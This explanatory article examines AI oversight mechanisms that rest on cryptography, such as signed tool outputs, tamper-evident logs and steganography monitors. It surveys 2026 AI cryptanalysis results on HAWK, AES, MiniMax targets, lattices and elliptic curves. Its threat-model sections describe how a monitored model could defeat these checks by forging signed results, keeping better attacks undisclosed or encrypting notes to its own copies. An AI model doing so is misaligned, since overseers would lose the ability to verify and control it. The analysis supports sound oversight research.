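# AI oversight mechanisms that assume the model cannot break cryptography

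## What cryptography guarantees and what it assumes

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and stopping it where necessary. Much of this work relies on cryptography, which protects information against anyone who wants to read it, alter it or fake its origin. Six mechanisms are relevant here. Digital signatures on the outputs of software tools keep a model from passing off an invented result as a real one. Tamper-evident logs reveal later edits to the record of what a model did. Encryption protects model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Watermarks and signed labels identify generated content. Monitors search model output for hidden messages. Authentication controls what can enter or leave a sandbox, the closed computing environment in which a model works. For each mechanism, the *monitored model* is the AI system it is meant to check, and the *overseer*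 is the people and trusted software that rely on it.

Designs of this kind seldom account for a monitored model that is good at *cryptanalysis*, the practice of finding ways to defeat a cryptographic scheme with less work than its designers intended. The risk such a model would pose depends on what the schemes guarantee and under what conditions.

### The building blocks

*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, lists the services that the basic components of cryptography, called *primitives*, can provide. Oversight mostly needs secrecy (only authorised parties can read the data), integrity (nobody can change the data unnoticed) and authenticity (the data came from the party it appears to come from).

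A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, and uses no key. It should be infeasible to find an input that produces a given fingerprint, or to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A software publisher can post a file's fingerprint on its website, and a user who computes the same fingerprint from the download knows that the file arrived intact. This check guarantees integrity only if the website can be trusted, because an attacker who can replace both the file and the fingerprint doesn't need to break the hash function.

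A *message authentication code* (MAC) lets a receiver check a message's integrity and authenticity using a secret key shared with the sender. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver recomputes the tag to check that it matches. Websites use MACs to recognise login tokens they issued. However, anyone who can check a tag can also make one. A *digital signature* avoids this problem because the signer makes the tag with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which is no practical help in making new signatures. For example, a phone checks the manufacturer's signature on an update before installing it.

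A *symmetric cipher* keeps data secret, using the same key to encrypt and decrypt it. AES, the standard cipher since 2001, protects laptop disks and most web traffic. Both sides must have the key beforehand. *Key exchange* lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. A browser does this whenever it opens a secure web page, then switches to a symmetric cipher for the rest of the visit.

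The older schemes for signatures and key exchange are RSA and a family based on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer would break both, so NIST has standardised *post-quantum* replacements: ML-KEM for key exchange, and ML-DSA and the hash-based SLH-DSA for signatures.

### RSA in small numbers

Nearly all of these guarantees rest on a hardness assumption, an unproven belief that some computation is infeasible. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, is a clear example.

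Take two secret primes, p = 3 and q = 11. The key's owner publishes their product, N = 33, along with a public exponent, e = 3. The owner also computes (p − 1)(q − 1) = 2 × 10 = 20 and looks for a private exponent d such that e × d leaves remainder 1 on division by 20. Here d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. A stranger who wants to send the number 4 computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner computes 31⁷, divides by 33, and gets the remainder 4 back. The private exponent also signs. The owner turns 4 into 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and anyone can confirm that 16³ = 4096 leaves remainder 4. (Real systems add padding and a hashing step.)

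An attacker who sees 33 and 3 can factor 33 into 3 and 11, use the factors to get 20, and then compute d. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, concludes more generally that a practical factoring algorithm would reveal the private key even if the software had no flaws. Factoring 33 is easy, but the public literature contains no feasible method for a 2,048-bit modulus, which has about 617 decimal digits. No theorem rules out such a method. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, attributed confidence that factoring is hard to "our ignorance of any good method" after more than twenty years of search, and noted that factoring algorithms had improved vastly over the same period.

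Other primitives rest on other assumptions. Elliptic-curve schemes depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. ML-KEM relies on the difficulty of recovering a secret from noisy equations over a structured lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). AES and the SHA-2 hash functions are secure only if nobody can undo their scrambling much faster than by trial and error.

Proving any of this is hard, because most cryptography needs *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. *Black-Box Reductions and Separations in Cryptography* (Fischlin, 2012) explains that their existence would imply P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have no fast solution method even though a computer can check a proposed solution fast. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) reports that the question was still open on 28 November 2026, although OpenAI and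 Anthropic had just published competing proofs about a problem that *AI's assault on the impossible* (Ya Libnan, 2026) calls a mathematical cousin of P versus NP.

Basu and Sabin (2026) write in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets would be at risk if AI settled whether P = NP. Only a proof that P = NP would create that risk, and only if it came with an algorithm fast enough to run. A proof that P ≠ NP would give cryptographers little reassurance, because it would guarantee only that hard instances exist. Encryption needs a way to generate hard instances on demand, together with their solutions, and nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that this is possible.

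### Security levels

Since no proof is available, cryptographers measure security by how much computation the best known attack needs. *Determining Strengths For Public Keys Used For Exchanging Symmetric Keys* (Orman and Hoffman, 2004) expresses strength as the base-2 logarithm of the estimated minimum number of computer operations an attacker needs. A *security level* of n bits thus means about 2ⁿ operations. At 128 bits that is roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations per second about eleven trillion years.

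Key length and security level can differ. AES with a 128-bit key has a security level of 128 bits because no known attack is much faster than trying every key. In Barker and Barker's tables, RSA needs a 3,072-bit modulus to reach the same level, and a 2,048-bit modulus gives only 112 bits, because known factoring methods are far faster than trying every possible divisor. Elliptic curves reach 128 bits with 256-bit keys. In a system that chains several primitives, the weakest one sets the level. If the system uses ML-KEM-512 to establish a 256-bit AES key, the data encrypted with that key has at most 128 bits of protection.

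These figures are estimates that change over time. Orman and Hoffman cite a 1996 recommendation of 90 bits, plus about two thirds of a bit per year to allow for faster hardware. By 2026 that rule gives 110 bits, close to the 112-bit minimum that NIST sets for newly protecting US government data. Advances in mathematics have not always been as predictable as those in hardware. SIKE, a post-quantum scheme that had passed early rounds of NIST's evaluation, was broken in 2022 by an attack that took an hour on an ordinary PC, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) recounts. Barker and Barker write that advances in cryptanalysis and the prospect of quantum computers have called into question the use of a single number to measure security. For post-quantum schemes they instead use five broad categories, each defined by comparison with the difficulty of searching for an AES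 key or a hash collision.

### What "broken" can mean

The mildest failure is a reduced work factor, where a new attack takes less work than the old one but is still infeasible. Much published cryptanalysis reports attacks of this kind or attacks on deliberately weakened targets. Such results reduce the safety margin but don't break any guarantee. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains, AES scrambles its input in 10, 12 or 14 rounds depending on key size, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds because the full cipher has withstood everything significant so far. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), that attack still needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ inputs chosen by the attacker.

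To find a *collision* in a hash function, an attacker can choose both inputs and needs any two different ones with the same hash. Finding a *second preimage* is harder because someone else has chosen the first input, and the attacker must find a different one with the same hash. By brute force, finding a collision in an n-bit hash takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs tried, while finding a second preimage takes about 2ⁿ. SHA-256 therefore offers 128 bits of security against collisions and 256 bits against brute-force search for a second preimage.

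This gap matters in practice because signature schemes sign a fingerprint instead of the full document. Someone who prepares two documents with the same fingerprint can get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the other. For this reason, Barker and Barker rate SHA-1, an old hash function, at less than 80 bits of security for signatures. They still rate it at 128 bits inside HMAC, a MAC construction whose security does not depend on collision resistance. Whether SHA-1 is broken therefore depends on how it is used. In oversight, a monitored model that writes the data the overseer hashes may be able to choose both colliding inputs.

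A *forgery* is a valid tag or signature on a message that the key's holder never approved. Some attacks produce forgeries only on messages the attacker can't control, which may be useless gibberish, while others work on any message the attacker chooses. *Key recovery* is worse than either, because the attacker can then do everything the key's holder can, and the resulting signatures are indistinguishable from genuine ones. Claude Mythos Preview did roughly this against a small version of HAWK, a candidate signature scheme that nobody had deployed, recovering keys equivalent to the signing keys in a few hours on one server.

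### Why signatures need less than key exchange

Signatures and key exchange both use a public key and a private key, but the security of one need not depend on the security of the other. A signature scheme can be built from a hash function alone. Leslie Lamport devised the simplest version in the 1970s, and it can be described in a paragraph.

Suppose a signer wants to sign a message's 256-bit fingerprint. For each of the 256 positions, the signer picks two random secrets, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1, and publishes the hashes of all 512. To sign, the signer reveals one secret per position, the one that matches the bit there. A verifier hashes the revealed secrets and compares them with the published list. Changing even one bit of the fingerprint would require the other secret for that position, and getting it from its published hash means reversing the hash function. The keys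 and signatures are large. With 32-byte secrets, the public key takes 16 kilobytes and a signature takes 8. Each key can also safely sign only one message. SLH-DSA addresses this limit by tying huge numbers of small keys together in trees of hashes under one short public key.

Key exchange, by contrast, requires two parties with no prior secret to agree on a value that an eavesdropper who hears every message cannot work out. *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations* (Impagliazzo and Rudich, 1990) gives strong evidence that one-way functions are not enough for this. It shows that if P = NP, an eavesdropper can break every key-exchange protocol in a world where everyone can query a random permutation (a one-to-one scrambling that is as hard to invert as any function can be). So a proof that key exchange follows from any one-way permutation would also prove P ≠ NP, if the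 proof treats the permutation as a black box.

A simpler theorem in the same paper, which leaves out the permutation, gives the intuition. The two strangers are Alice and Bob, and the eavesdropper is Eve. Alice's only link to Bob is their conversation, since everything else she uses is her own random choices. If P = NP, Eve can randomly sample a complete set of steps that Alice could have taken, consistent with the conversation Eve overheard. Bob cannot tell this sampled Alice from the real one, so Eve finds Bob's secret exactly as often as Alice does.

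The result applies only to black-box proofs, so a non-black-box construction might get round it, and Impagliazzo and Rudich knew of one cryptographic construction of that kind. MIT lecture notes from 2025 still listed building key exchange from one-way functions among the famous open problems. Every key-exchange scheme in use relies on algebraic structure in addition to one-wayness. Bitansky, Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan (2016) point out in *Structure vs Hardness through the Obfuscation Lens* that this structure, which may be what makes the advanced applications possible, is also a reason to doubt that the underlying problems are hard.

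### Five worlds and three scenarios

Impagliazzo's 1995 paper described five possible worlds through the story of a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem that the teacher can solve and Gauss cannot. In *Algorithmica*, P = NP or something close to it holds, and Gauss can find any answer that the teacher could check. In *Heuristica*, hard problems exist, but finding one takes the teacher about as much effort as solving it takes Gauss. In *Pessiland*, the teacher can easily pose hard problems but cannot solve them either. Ordinary cryptography is impossible in these three worlds.

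*Minicrypt* has one-way functions, so the teacher can set a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer the teacher knows. Ciphers, MACs and signatures all work there, but two strangers cannot agree on a secret in public. In *Cryptomania* they can, so the teacher and a favourite pupil can talk aloud in front of the class and settle on a problem that both can solve and Gauss cannot. The real world currently looks like Cryptomania, though Impagliazzo called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

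Three scenarios translate this into the schemes that oversight mechanisms use.

| Scenario | What fails | What still works | Nearest world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | RSA and elliptic curves | ML-KEM, ML-DSA, SLH-DSA, AES, hash functions, MACs | Cryptomania |
| B | Schemes on structured lattices as well, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA | SLH-DSA, AES, hash functions, MACs | Minicrypt |
| C | Symmetric ciphers and hash functions as well | Only guarantees that need no hardness assumption | Pessiland, Heuristica or Algorithmica |

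The scenarios match the worlds only loosely, because they concern the few dozen functions that people have standardised, while the worlds concern every function that could exist. Scenario B would not prove that key exchange is impossible, since schemes based on other mathematics might remain secure. One candidate is McEliece, which uses error-correcting codes and is nearly fifty years old, although AI Frontiers reports an August 2026 attack that, by preliminary estimates, could find its key with less computation than NIST's thresholds require. Likewise, AES and SHA-2 could both be broken while some less elegant cipher remained secure. A surviving alternative would be of little immediate help to an overseer whose system has only the standard schemes built in.

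Scenario C is by far the least likely of the three, though the argument for this is about plausibility and is not a proof. In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026) borrows an old remark that cryptography is a mixture of mathematics and muddle. RSA, elliptic curves and lattices are rich in mathematics that a discovery might exploit, and Cook sees no reason why lattices should be immune. AES and SHA-256 are mostly muddle, and few people expect a theorem to break them. There are also many ways to scramble data but very few known ways to build key exchange, so a single insight could do much more damage to key exchange.

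Cook also argues that a run of AI proofs is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because proving a conjecture that everyone already believed breaks no cipher, and an attack needs a new idea. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, Green went further and said that there could be no better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, since the world is just now choosing its post-quantum schemes. Green added that this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems or the real world turned out to be Minicrypt.

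### Guarantees without assumptions

Some protection holds even in scenario C because it is *information-theoretic*, meaning that the attacker lacks the information to succeed, however much computing power or mathematical talent is available. With *computational* security, an attack exists but would take too much computation to carry out.

The *one-time pad* is the standard example. Sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, and the sender combines the two bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If an eavesdropper intercepts 1011, the message could be 0101 with key 1110, or 1010 with key 0001. Every four-bit message corresponds to exactly one key, and all keys were equally likely, so the intercepted text gives the eavesdropper no reason to favour any message over another, no matter how much computing power they have.

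The one-time pad needs a key that is truly random, as long as everything it protects, and never reused, and the parties must share it over a channel that is already secure. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that perfect secrecy essentially requires keys this long. Fischlin adds that securely encrypting messages longer than the key implies the existence of one-way functions, which is unproved. The pad also doesn't protect integrity, since flipping a bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the message. One-time authentication codes, which MIT's *Lecture 24* (2024) credits to Wegman and Carter, provide integrity with short keys and no hardness assumption. Beyond these methods, Impagliazzo's description of Algorithmica leaves physical identification, which requires a measurement that nobody can counterfeit and a channel that nobody can tamper with.

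### Breaking, using and going around

A model can bypass a cryptographic safeguard without any cryptanalysis. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) repeats a distinction from a 2000 book between cryptography, which is mathematics, and digital security, which involves "complex, unstable, buggy computers". An attacker who finds a program that skips a signature check, or a private key in a readable file, has exploited a bug without breaking the mathematics. Barker and Barker, writing from a standards perspective, also warn that weak implementations, poor physical security and weak protocols can make sound algorithms useless.

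A model can also use cryptography well. If it encrypts a note to another copy of itself with AES, it relies on AES being strong rather than breaking it, and an overseer who wants to read the note would benefit from a weakness in AES.

The three cases call for different responses. A patch fixes a bug, often within days. A broken primitive needs replacing wherever it appears, and AI Frontiers cites a NIST figure of 10 to 20 years for bringing new algorithms into general use. Patches and stronger algorithms don't help against skilled use, so the overseer has to control what the model may send and to whom.

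### The hidden premise

Standard definitions of security already cover AI, because they require a scheme to resist every efficient attacker and, as Zhang observes, an AI system is just another efficient attacker. The evidence that a given scheme meets the definition is the weak point, since it consists mostly of people's failed public attempts to break the scheme.

Let L be the security level implied by the best public attack, M the level implied by the best attack the monitored model knows, and B the computing effort available to the model, all in bits. The guarantee holds if M is comfortably greater than B. The overseer can look up L and estimate B, but cannot observe M. To infer that M is greater than B because L is, the overseer must assume that M is at least L, which means that *the monitored model knows no better attack than the best public one*. The six mechanisms depend on this assumption,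 but their designs rarely state it.

The premise is stronger than the guarantee requires. With L = 128 and B = 70, a model with a secret attack that takes 2⁴⁰ times less work than any published one would still fall short, because M = 88 exceeds B. A margin of this kind can absorb a reduced work factor, but not a collapse like SIKE's.

Impagliazzo's worlds deliberately exclude the case where a monitored model finds an attack and does not disclose it, because he assumes that whenever an algorithm exists, the inhabitants know it. In this case, the model and its overseer are in different worlds, and the overseer's tables of key sizes do not account for the attack. Some people already know of cryptographic weaknesses that the public does not. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI companies have privately disclosed previously unknown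 weaknesses in current encryption systems, which government agencies say pose no immediate and widespread threat.

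## What AI systems have found in cryptography up to December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company MiniMax reported in the second half of 2026 that AI models had made advances in cryptanalysis. Nearly everything they published concerns schemes that nobody uses or weakened versions of widely used ones. In December, the US government and two of the companies said that AI had also found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but they gave almost no details.

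### The end of HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Its designers submitted it in June 2023 to a NIST process for additional signature standards, and by May 2026 it was one of nine remaining candidates and the only one based on lattices. According to the designers' website, *Hawk*, its main advantages were speed and small size, with a HAWK-512 signature taking 555 bytes.

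Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes several copies of the model working together for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. They read the literature, tried out ideas and ran experiments. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave general advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible, but another pursued it, and after they exchanged messages the two agreed that it worked.

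The attack uses a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice, so it does not work on other lattice schemes. For HAWK-256, a small version, it reduces the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's released code has an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026).

HAWK-512, which targeted 128 bits of security, still cannot be broken in practice. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) puts the new estimate of its security at no more than 108 bits and, speculatively, as low as 81. On a machine performing a billion billion operations per second, 2¹⁰⁸ operations would take about ten million years and 2⁸¹ about four weeks.

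HAWK's designers withdrew it as a candidate on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack. They explained that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive with other lattice schemes. Anthropic's post and The Hacker News describe it as a candidate because that was its status at the time of the announcement. Encryption Consulting, a security firm, reports that NIST has since marked the scheme as withdrawn. Qtonic Quantum (2026), another vendor, reports that an independent cryptographer confirmed the attack about five hours after the public posting and that the withdrawal came after about 17 hours. The designers had more time than that to consider the attack, since Anthropic had sent it to them in June.

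That delay is an example of the oversight mechanisms' premise failing. For at least four weeks, the best public attack on HAWK-256 implied a security level of L = 64 bits, while the model's own attack implied M = 38. An overseer relying on HAWK-256 against a model with a computing budget of B = 50 bits would have calculated a safety margin of 14 bits when there was a shortfall of 12, and nothing in the public literature would have warned them. No harm followed, because nobody had deployed HAWK and Anthropic was looking for such attacks.

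### AES and other symmetric ciphers

The result on AES, which Anthropic announced the same day, is much smaller. Mythos made the best attack on AES-128 reduced from 10 rounds to 7 between 200 and 800 times faster, depending on how one measures running time. This cuts the work of attacking the weakened cipher by 8 to 10 bits but doesn't affect the full cipher. The attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs, or about 6.5 × 10³² bytes of data encrypted under a single key, so overseers who encrypt with AES don't need to change anything. Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, judged the HAWK and AES results to be very different in quality.

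How the model found the attack is more informative than the speedup, because evaluators who stopped at its first refusal would have concluded that it could do nothing against AES. It initially declined to try, on the grounds that AES was too well studied for anything new to turn up. A researcher replied only that models tend to think the problem impossible and need a lot of prompting. In response, the model rewrote its own working setup to call for new ideas. The researcher then suggested trying seven rounds and sent three more messages of encouragement, none with technical content. The model had the main idea three days later and the finished attack after a billion tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word). The work again cost roughly $100,000.

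Anyone can test the HAWK attack, which runs from start to finish, by generating a key and seeing whether the code recovers it. The AES attack is harder to check because nobody can run it. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the model's week of work on it was correct. An overseer who finds an impractical-looking attack in a model's notes may face the same delay before knowing whether a security margin has shrunk.

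Anthropic also listed several results that it had studied less closely. The most striking is an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that is part of an international standard. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of inputs and 2⁸⁶ units of work. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ inputs and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. A desktop can do roughly 2⁴⁵ simple operations in that time, so the gain is about 40 bits, compared with 8 to 10 for AES. The model also recovered keys from a version of Serpent, another cipher, cut from 32 rounds to 6, and sped up attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten. None of these attacks reaches a full-strength cipher, and the one on LEA leaves 11 rounds unbroken.

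### MiniMax and the old candidates

Four months later, on 20 November 2026, MiniMax published attacks found by an unreleased research model called MIM, suggesting that Anthropic's lead in this field was short. Many of the targets came from CryptanalysisBench, a collection that academics had built with Anthropic from past entries in NIST competitions. MIM worked on the entries for which no practical attack was known.

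| Target | Type of scheme | Outcome | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall-256 | Hash function, entrant in the SHA-3 competition | First practical collisions | 0.045 seconds on one core |
| Blender-256 | Hash function, entrant in the SHA-3 competition | Collisions in the full function | 0.36 to 2.3 seconds on one core |
| LOCKER | Post-quantum candidate | Recovery of the shared secret, at every key size | 2 seconds |
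| ROLLO-I-128 | Post-quantum candidate that reached the second round | Recovery of a key equivalent to the private key | About 6 seconds on one core |

These attacks completely break the designs as submitted, at their full sizes. NIST did not choose those designs, and few cryptographers had reason to keep studying them. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) notes that the work does not establish attacks on AES, RSA or SHA-256.

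MIM also found more than a dozen unreported bugs in the reference code published with the schemes. The code for DRS, a lattice signature candidate, had one ampersand where it needed two. Earlier reviewers had missed this error, which makes the verification program accept forged signatures. MIM produced such forgeries in under a second using only the public key. The bug can be fixed with one keystroke, whereas ROLLO would need a new design, but a forged signature does the same damage to anyone relying on the check whether it exploits a coding error or a design flaw.

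Some of MIM's targets were more reputable. *MiniMax Says Its Secret AI Model Cracked Cryptographic Puzzles* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model recovered keys from SBC-VOLE, a signature scheme presented at a leading conference in 2025, and forged messages under COLM, which encrypts and authenticates data in one step. The forgery needed only two messages encrypted under the genuine key. COLM uses a block cipher such as AES, and nobody has broken AES, so the weakness presumably lies in how COLM combines its components. Overseers therefore cannot show that a system is secure just by checking that it is built from secure primitives.

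The remaining results are about speed. TechNode reports that MiniMax recovered 94 private keys, 55 of them new solutions, in a public contest on McEliece, the code-based scheme that is a possible fallback if lattices fail. Some recoveries were 43,400 times faster than with earlier software. The contest's keys differ from those of a real McEliece system in more than size, so this doesn't measure how strong the real ones are. MIM also recovered a HAWK key in 30 minutes on a single core. Anthropic's code had used 96 cores for nearly four hours, or about 700 times as much processor time. Once the idea behind an attack is public, a second model can evidently greatly reduce the processor time it needs within months.

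MiniMax released papers and code for its successes but, as Faisal points out, did not report how many schemes it had failed to break, which makes the results hard to forecast from. Breaking six of ten attempted designs would suggest that most lightly studied cryptography is vulnerable, while breaking six of a hundred would suggest something closer to the usual rate of failure.

### The lattice papers

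Ten days later Anthropic published a collection of results on lattices, and these do concern standards in use. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on *module lattices*, which have a repeating algebraic structure that keeps keys small and computation fast. Unstructured lattices lack this structure, which makes them less efficient but may leave fewer ways to attack them. Anthropic had shown the work on 16 November to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which issued a statement on 30 November.

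CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) singles out a quantum algorithm that solves certain module-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Cryptographers had believed that the time needed to solve these problems grows exponentially, roughly like 2ⁿ, where n measures the size of each structured component of the lattice. For a fixed number of components, the new algorithm's running time grows like 2 raised to the power (log₂ n)², leaving out constants.

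If n doubles from 256 to 512, the exponent of an exponential attack also doubles, while (log n)² rises only from 64 to 81. At n = 65,536, the two exponents would be 65,536 and 256. Making the components bigger therefore adds far less security against a quantum attacker than previously thought.

Real systems use values of n small enough that constant factors determine whether the new algorithm is practical. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more components, which also makes the algorithm slower. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest standard versions with it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Previously known attacks are still much better for an attacker, but they need about as much work as searching for a 128-bit AES key, which is already out of reach.

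No monitored model could run the new algorithm, since it requires a large quantum computer. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. For an overseer, the papers matter mainly as a warning about where attacks might come from, because the speedup exploits the same structure that makes the standards efficient. CIRG expects researchers to improve the algorithm soon, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will ever make a real system easier to break. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the same concern covers FN-DSA, a third lattice standard, and advises people who use any of the three to change nothing for now, because rushing to replace keys and making a mistake is the greater risk. Anthropic has become "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two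 standards" over the long run, as quoted in Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

A separate attack on structured lattices needs no quantum computer. It builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. CIRG describes the attack's running time as slightly less than exponential, a far smaller gain than Anthropic's.

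Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its theorems strengthen the theoretical case for their security. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that the mainstream unstructured schemes are secure against quantum computers. It also asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put into each. Such reports would especially help overseers, who cannot observe M, the level implied by a model's best attack. If strong models fail against a scheme after a known amount of work, that is some evidence that M is not far below L.

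### Weaknesses without names

On 2 December 2026 NSA (2026), the US government's lead agency for making and breaking codes, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told the owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum schemes. In a joint statement the same day, NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's national cyber director said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight large technology companies backed the move (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). None of these statements named an affected scheme. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could explain the matter were staying quiet.

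People guessed at the missing information. Otto's article, for instance, linked the NSA advisory to the lattice papers. Geller (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Two days later the companies corrected part of this. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic schemes on which the internet relies. The flaws lie in the mathematics of these schemes, not in software. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said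 they had brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years out to the first half of 2027.

Outside cryptographers tried to work out the rest from the NSA guidance. Under that guidance, anyone who cannot yet use post-quantum schemes should fall back on the strongest approved older ones, from a list called CNSA 1.0. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, reasons that whatever is on the list must still be acceptable. In a post excerpted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda similarly concluded that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys are probably broken or much weaker than believed, while RSA and the larger P-384 curve might remain usable for a while. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a new quantum algorithm would not be a threat until there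 was a machine to run it.

Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. But Wang cites the *Financial Times* for the claim that RSA is not affected. Prince may have been giving safe advice about what to replace, since quantum computers threaten both. Wang's suspicion that the NSA had known of the weakness since 2015 is speculation.

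On 7 December the *New York Times* reported that the weakness affects elliptic-curve cryptography. According to the newspaper's sources, as summarised in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic had known about it since at least October, OpenAI reproduced the finding in November, and exploiting it takes no quantum computer. The sources said that only a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography was affected, and the severity was unknown. *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026) reports that by 8 December no company or agency had confirmed which curves were involved. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, had called one curve, BN254, insecure.

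How many systems are affected depends on what "weaker version" means. It could mean the 256-bit curves as opposed to longer ones, which would fit Valsorda's reading. These curves are widely used. Wang lists Chrome, Firefox, Signal and WhatsApp among the programs that have used one of them, Curve25519, by default. Or it could mean a special family such as BN254, which blockchain systems use for certain compact proofs. In that case most ordinary signatures and key exchanges would be unaffected. The guidance suggests the wider reading, because NSA would have little reason to steer everyone away from 256-bit curves over a flaw in a specialised one. But CNSA 1.0 had left out 256-bit curves since 2015, so the fallback list may reflect an old policy more than a new discovery.

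If the reported dates are right, a model had found a weakness in deployed cryptography at least a month before the public had any hint of it, and overseers still cannot look up the new security level. The companies have restricted access to the findings, whereas the HAWK attack was published and everyone could measure it. The restriction is sensible while systems remain exposed. NSA is also considering limits on further research of this kind.

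### How far it could go

Aumasson's post, written three days after Anthropic's July announcement, is the most detailed case for expecting little. Aumasson predicts that language models won't break any established cryptographic scheme, and argues the point at length for symmetric schemes, meaning ciphers, hash functions and MACs. Like Cook, Aumasson argues mainly that these schemes have no mathematical structure to exploit. BLAKE3, for example, is a long sequence of simple operations on bits, mixed so that none of the usual mathematical descriptions simplifies the whole. Green compares designing a cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement, and doubts that many more hours of raw intelligence would change the outcome.

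Aumasson also argues that nearly all attacks on such schemes belong to one family, *differential cryptanalysis*, which looks for changes to the input that affect the output in a slightly predictable way. Researchers have explored this area so thoroughly that a new class of attack is unlikely. Finding useful patterns often takes experiments, which are harder for a language model than pure reasoning. The standard ways of building larger systems out of ciphers have security proofs. The established designs have also survived thousands of hours of attempts to break them, most of which failed and so were never published.

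Waterfall and Blender are symmetric designs too, and MIM found collisions in both within seconds, so the lack of an obvious mathematical structure can't be enough by itself to make a design secure. Security proofs are not fully reassuring either. Aumasson reports that language models he asked to check the proofs in papers from a major 2026 conference found problems in most of them, though a faulty proof does not make the result false. Confidence in symmetric designs therefore rests mostly on a long record of failed attacks. In Anthropic's tests, the model gained 8 to 10 bits against weakened AES, which researchers have studied intensively for decades, and around 40 against weakened LEA, which has had much less attention. Two ciphers are too few to establish a rule, but the difference is in the direction Aumasson's argument predicts.

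Aumasson also allows for exceptions, such as Poseidon and some other newer hash functions. These have a deliberately simple algebraic form so that programs can efficiently prove statements about the hashed data. That simplicity might also help an attacker, so an overseer who relies on such proofs should not assume that Poseidon is as safe as SHA-256.

Anthropic expects language models to find more flaws in cryptography. It notes that within a year they went from being unable to attack even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years, and it sees no reason to assume that progress will stop. It also warns that many ciphers protecting modern systems have had too little study and might contain weaknesses that models will soon be able to find.

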